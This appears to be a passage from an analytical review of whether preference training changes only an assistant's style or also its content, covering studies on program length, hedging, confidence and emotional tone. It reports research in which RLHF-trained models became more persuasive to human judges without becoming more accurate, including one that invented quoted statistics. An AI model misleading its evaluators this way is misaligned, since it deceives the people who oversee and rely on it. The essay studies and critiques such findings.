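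- Every token counts equally. A single "cannot" near the start can turn help into a refusal, and the base model will then agree with most of the tokens that follow.
- Ranks hide changes in probability. If training raises the right answer from 40% to 95%, and it was already the base model's first choice, the comparison records no change.

The pattern isn't specific to preference optimisation either. Lin and colleagues found similar proportions, and many of the same words, in two other 7B assistants tuned with SFT only.

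### The hypothesis as a question of program length

Later work has kept the hypothesis alive but changed its meaning. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes it as consistent with findings that post-training changes concentrate in early tokens and stylistic markers, as that 2026 paper's review of earlier work puts it. The fullest revision comes from Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They object that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "formats" precisely enough to settle the argument, and they replace these terms with one quantity:

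$$C(T_\delta\mid\theta)=\min_{P}\big\{\operatorname{len}(P):\operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta)\ge\delta\big\}$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ a target score, $\theta$ the weights of a model, and $P_\theta$ a program that can use those weights. The complexity of the task is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target score. A program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small set of adjustments to the weights. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pre-trained model is available.

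Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program that works, but the length of any working program is an upper limit on it. In tests on mathematics, translation and following instructions, some programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Base models could also score well, but sometimes only with programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training cut the required length by several orders of magnitude.

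The new definition helps with an older dispute. Critics, including Lambert, had pointed out that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, and concluded that the hypothesis was incomplete. Under the new definition, a base model can contain most of what a task requires and still need substantial training before it is easily accessible.

But the length of a program is not evidence of whether it changes style. "Refuse every request" and "always agree with the user" are very short programs, and either would greatly change what an assistant tells people. The revised hypothesis is therefore a version of the modest claim, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues have made more precise and supported well. The bold claim needs a different kind of test.

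### Answers that convince people more often

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether a model's answers were right and whether people believed them. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage averaging 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote programs for problems with an average of 34 automatic tests each.

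The researchers trained SFT models further with PPO. For the reading task they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, a stand-in for the quick checks that people make. They asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students of computing or engineering to judge the output, allowing three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

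| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers people accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| People's error rate | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that people accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the answers became more persuasive without becoming more correct. With the task-specific reward, people's judgements were less accurate than chance.

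Part of the change was in form. Arguments became more consistent, and incorrect programs became harder to read because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Content can also change even if the final choice of answer stays the same. In one example, the trained model invented quotations with statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

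### What went wrong in the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for this experiment and reran part of it. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), they report that the software had cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, as judged by GPT-4o. The reward model was given no passage at all, so it could reward an argument for sounding plausible but could not check it. The assistant usually had too little of the passage to find the right answer.

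The SFT model that Wen and colleagues released chose option B 88.5% of the time. In the reruns, models trained with PPO gave the same letter in about 98% of their answers.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, used the newer Llama 3.1 and let the assistant write out its reasoning. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, about chance, to 72%. When they withheld the passages again in the newer setup, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the text accounted for most of the improvement. In the original setup, the reward had risen at the expense of accuracy. This did not happen in the newer setup even without the passages, so the choice of model or the written reasoning must also have mattered.

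Wen and colleagues reply that limited information is realistic, because people who rate answers often can't check a long source. That is a fair reason to limit what the reward model sees, but few developers would deliberately hide the passage from the assistant. The rerun covered only the Arena reward and had no human evaluators. The programming result is less affected, though the software also cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

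The original error rates still show how people judged those models' answers. They are best read as evidence of what can happen when the reward can't track whether answers are correct, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF has this effect.

The rerun is evidence against the bold claim, because a reward model trained on preferences changed which answers the assistant gave, and many more of them were right. The rerun does not refute the modest claim, because Llama 3.1 could probably read a story before this training and may only have learned to use that ability in the required format.

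### How confident an answer sounds

Readers also judge an answer by how sure it sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave assistants hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or cautiously and uncertainly. One group of crowd workers rated the quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. The researchers also checked a sample for errors themselves.

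Crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive answers. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68. The correlation doesn't establish which caused the other, since good answers may also sound more assured, but the missed errors suggest that tone affects judgements of fact. RM-Bench similarly found that reward models often scored polished wrong answers above plain correct ones.

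The evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is thin, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at equal quality ratings, but the two have different base models, and Command had also been trained on preference scores, though not with the same kind of RLHF. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked models multiple-choice questions and counted strengtheners, such as "I'm certain", and weakeners, such as "I'm not sure, maybe". In OpenAI's GPT-3 family, the base and SFT models used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. The GPT-3 result suggests that the RLHF stage caused the change, although outsiders can't confirm that OpenAI changed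 nothing else between those models.

The researchers also found a likely cause by scoring short responses about capital cities with OpenAssistant's reward model. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengthened ones 0.82 and weakened ones −1.86. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would choose the plain statement over the weakened one 99.7% of the time. But in the human comparisons used to train that reward model, weakeners were only slightly more common in rejected texts (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). Strengtheners were also a little more common in rejected texts, so the raters seem to have disliked hedging without especially liking certainty. The two tests used different texts, but the gap between their results is large enough to suggest that the reward model exaggerated the raters' mild dislike of hedging. The newer reward models in Fein and colleagues' study also penalised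 hedges.

### What readers do with a hedge

In a separate experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening words of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, and about as often on statements that expressed certainty. When the opening words expressed uncertainty, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

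Adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer therefore made almost no difference to what people did, while removing "I'm not sure" reversed their behaviour. OpenAI's rule of thumb is to consider whether an expression of uncertainty would affect the user's behaviour. By that test, "I'm certain" counts as form here and "I'm not sure" counts as content.

The effects of overconfidence also lasted. Other participants played 50 rounds with feedback, and for some of them the assistant was confidently wrong in five of the first 20. In later rounds, when its wording was reliable again, this group made the right decision only 86% of the time. A group that had instead seen five correct answers with needless hedging recovered to 98%.

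### Confidence in newer models

Recent work generally finds that the problem persists, but it often measures a different kind of confidence. A model can express certainty in words, assign a high probability to its own text, or state a numerical chance of being right, and these three measures can differ. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that hedging words do not reliably track a model's internal certainty. When a model hedges less, readers might therefore lose a useful warning or a meaningless one.

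*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tracks confident errors across checkpoints of two open models, Zephyr and Tülu 3. It reports that DPO amplified these errors in both models and that RLVR also increased them. It measures confidence using the probability a model assigns to its own answer, which may not show in the wording. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) also uses token probabilities, and finds that SFT and reinforcement learning shift them in distinct ways in reasoning models. *Position* (2026) reviews evidence that modern models are often overconfident when they state their confidence as a number, and can become more so after reinforcement learning.

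Together, these results strongly suggest that post-training changes more than style. They don't establish how much of the change appears in the text that readers see. Measuring wording, probability and accuracy at the same checkpoints would answer that question, and researchers already have methods for isolating the wording. For example, *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a language model to extract every hedge from an answer and remove any factual content from those hedges.

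### Emotion in summaries

Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* that RLHF removes emotion from summaries. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, and scored the sentiment of the summaries with an automatic classifier. Their main measure is the variance of those scores. In their example, an SFT summary calls a situation "deeply concerning", and the RLHF version replaces this with a neutral statement.

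| Training | KL coefficient β | Sentiment variance | Change from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
| PPO | 0.10 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.20 | 0.073 | −65% |

The headline figures are a reduction of 30–40% for PPO and 25–30% for DPO, but the table gives wider ranges. More surprisingly, the variance falls steadily within each method as β rises. A larger β holds the model closer to the SFT model, so at a high enough value the variance should return to 0.210. The KL penalty alone can't make a model more neutral than the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues found a similar unexplained result, also in summaries, so the cause may lie in how such training behaves.

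Krasitskii and colleagues nevertheless attribute about 82% of the suppression of emotional words to the KL penalty. Their figures don't support this. For each part of the objective, the positive and negative shares add up to one: 0.42 and 0.58 for the reward model, and 0.18 and 0.82 for the KL penalty. The 82% therefore appears to be the negative share of the penalty's effect, which doesn't measure how much of the total suppression the penalty caused.

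Other numbers are also inconsistent. The researchers say their remedy, a weaker penalty on emotional words, reduces the loss by 18–22%, but the reduction calculated from their variance figures is 42–52%. They also report stronger suppression in Finnish and Hungarian, although summaries in both languages vary more than the English ones. They don't give an SFT baseline for each language.

Variance is an awkward measure because it would also fall if every summary became equally cheerful. Two other results are more useful. The difference between the sentiment of the source and the summary grew from 0.082 to 0.145 on a standard measure of distance between distributions. Three people who compared 50 pairs also found the RLHF summaries more neutral. This is modest evidence that RLHF flattened emotion in these models, but it only weakly indicates why.

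The result may not extend to other tasks. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, commercial assistants added emotional language when they edited students' essays. A flat summary also doesn't mean that the model has lost the ability to recognise emotion. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that base models already encode emotion and that post-training reorganises the encoding, which again fits the modest claim.

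### Lambert's defence of style

Lambert accepts that RLHF is largely about style but denies that this makes it trivial. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, he argues that style "is intertwined with what the information is". He adds that retelling known material well can produce a bestselling book, and that making a model clearer or more fun to use is valuable.

Lambert's main example compares how two versions of Tülu 3 70B answer the question "What is reinforcement learning from human feedback?" The SFT version writes four paragraphs of prose. The DPO version writes numbered points with bold labels and sections on applications and challenges. Only the DPO answer explains the central part of the method, which is that people compare pairs of actions and the agent infers a reward function from their choices. Lambert describes the information in the two answers as similar, but the example supports his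 argument more strongly than he says, because the change of style brought in a better explanation. However, this is a single pair of answers, and other pairs might show the reverse.

The experiments on confidence are a firmer test. In Zhou and colleagues' game, half of the answers were wrong, so relying on all of them would have been right half the time. Adding expressions of uncertainty to the wrong answers and expressions of certainty to the right ones let participants make the right decision 97% of the time, although few of them could have known the capitals they were asked about.

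That benefit depended on the wording matching the facts. Hosking and colleagues' assertive answers had the same kind of framing, but their wording didn't match the facts, and readers caught fewer errors. Lambert himself says that longer answers "can feel more thorough, helpful, or even trustworthy" to people who judge them quickly. A preference vote can't show whether an answer that feels trustworthy deserves trust. Lambert establishes that style matters to usefulness, but he needs evidence of how well readers do with the answers to show that preference optimisation usually makes them more useful.

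He also acknowledges that developers can push a model towards chattiness until its mathematics or programming suffers. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores, and the Olmo 3 team chose a checkpoint that reasoned better over those with the best chat ratings.

### When the wording is the claim

Some of the dispute is about how to define form and content. Deleting a hedge, such as "I believe" in the sentence about President Bush, changes both the wording and the claim, and the same can be true of other features. Deleting "deeply concerning" from a summary removes the writer's judgement. If a researcher calls a finding "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", cutting the contrast removes the admission that nobody has tested it, though many other contrasts add only emphasis.

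Content also influences wording. When UltraFeedback told models to be honest, they used "not X but Y" more often. A request about tone can also affect whether users get an answer. Hosking and colleagues' instruction to sound cautious raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%.

The claim that preference optimisation changes only style is true by definition if we count every change as style. Lin and colleagues do this to some extent when they class safety disclaimers as stylistic. A critic can do the opposite and count every lost adverb as a lost claim, but neither approach shows what preference optimisation did.

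### Measures that avoid the dispute

A better test uses an outcome that is the same however one labels the words. Accuracy against an independent answer key is the simplest, but it misses too much on its own. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. It hedges 30 of the 40 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones. Training then removes every hedge and changes nothing else. If readers rely on 90% of plain answers and 10% of hedged ones, roughly as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the result is:

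| | With hedges | Without hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 60 |
| Right answers that readers rely on | 46 | 54 |
| Wrong answers that readers rely on | 12 | 36 |

Accuracy is unchanged, but readers now accept three times as many wrong answers, and the number of cases they judge correctly has fallen from 74 to 58. A study of readers' decisions would detect this without first settling whether a hedge counts as style. Wen and colleagues took this approach by measuring how often readers accepted wrong answers, and their measure is sound despite the faults in their model training.

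Calibration, the match between expressed confidence and accuracy, is easier to measure because it needs no readers. In Zhou and colleagues' multiple-choice tests, answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, so the weakeners did carry some information. Similarly, researchers can compare a summary with its source, as long as people confirm the classifier's results. For a contrast, they can ask whether the context calls for it, as in the Mandarin study, though people don't always agree.

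Token counts, hedge counts and sentiment variance can show that a text has changed, but not whether the change would affect what a reader believes or does. Chandna and colleagues' repaired training run would be a good case for testing this, since it raised accuracy and nobody has yet asked people to judge its answers.
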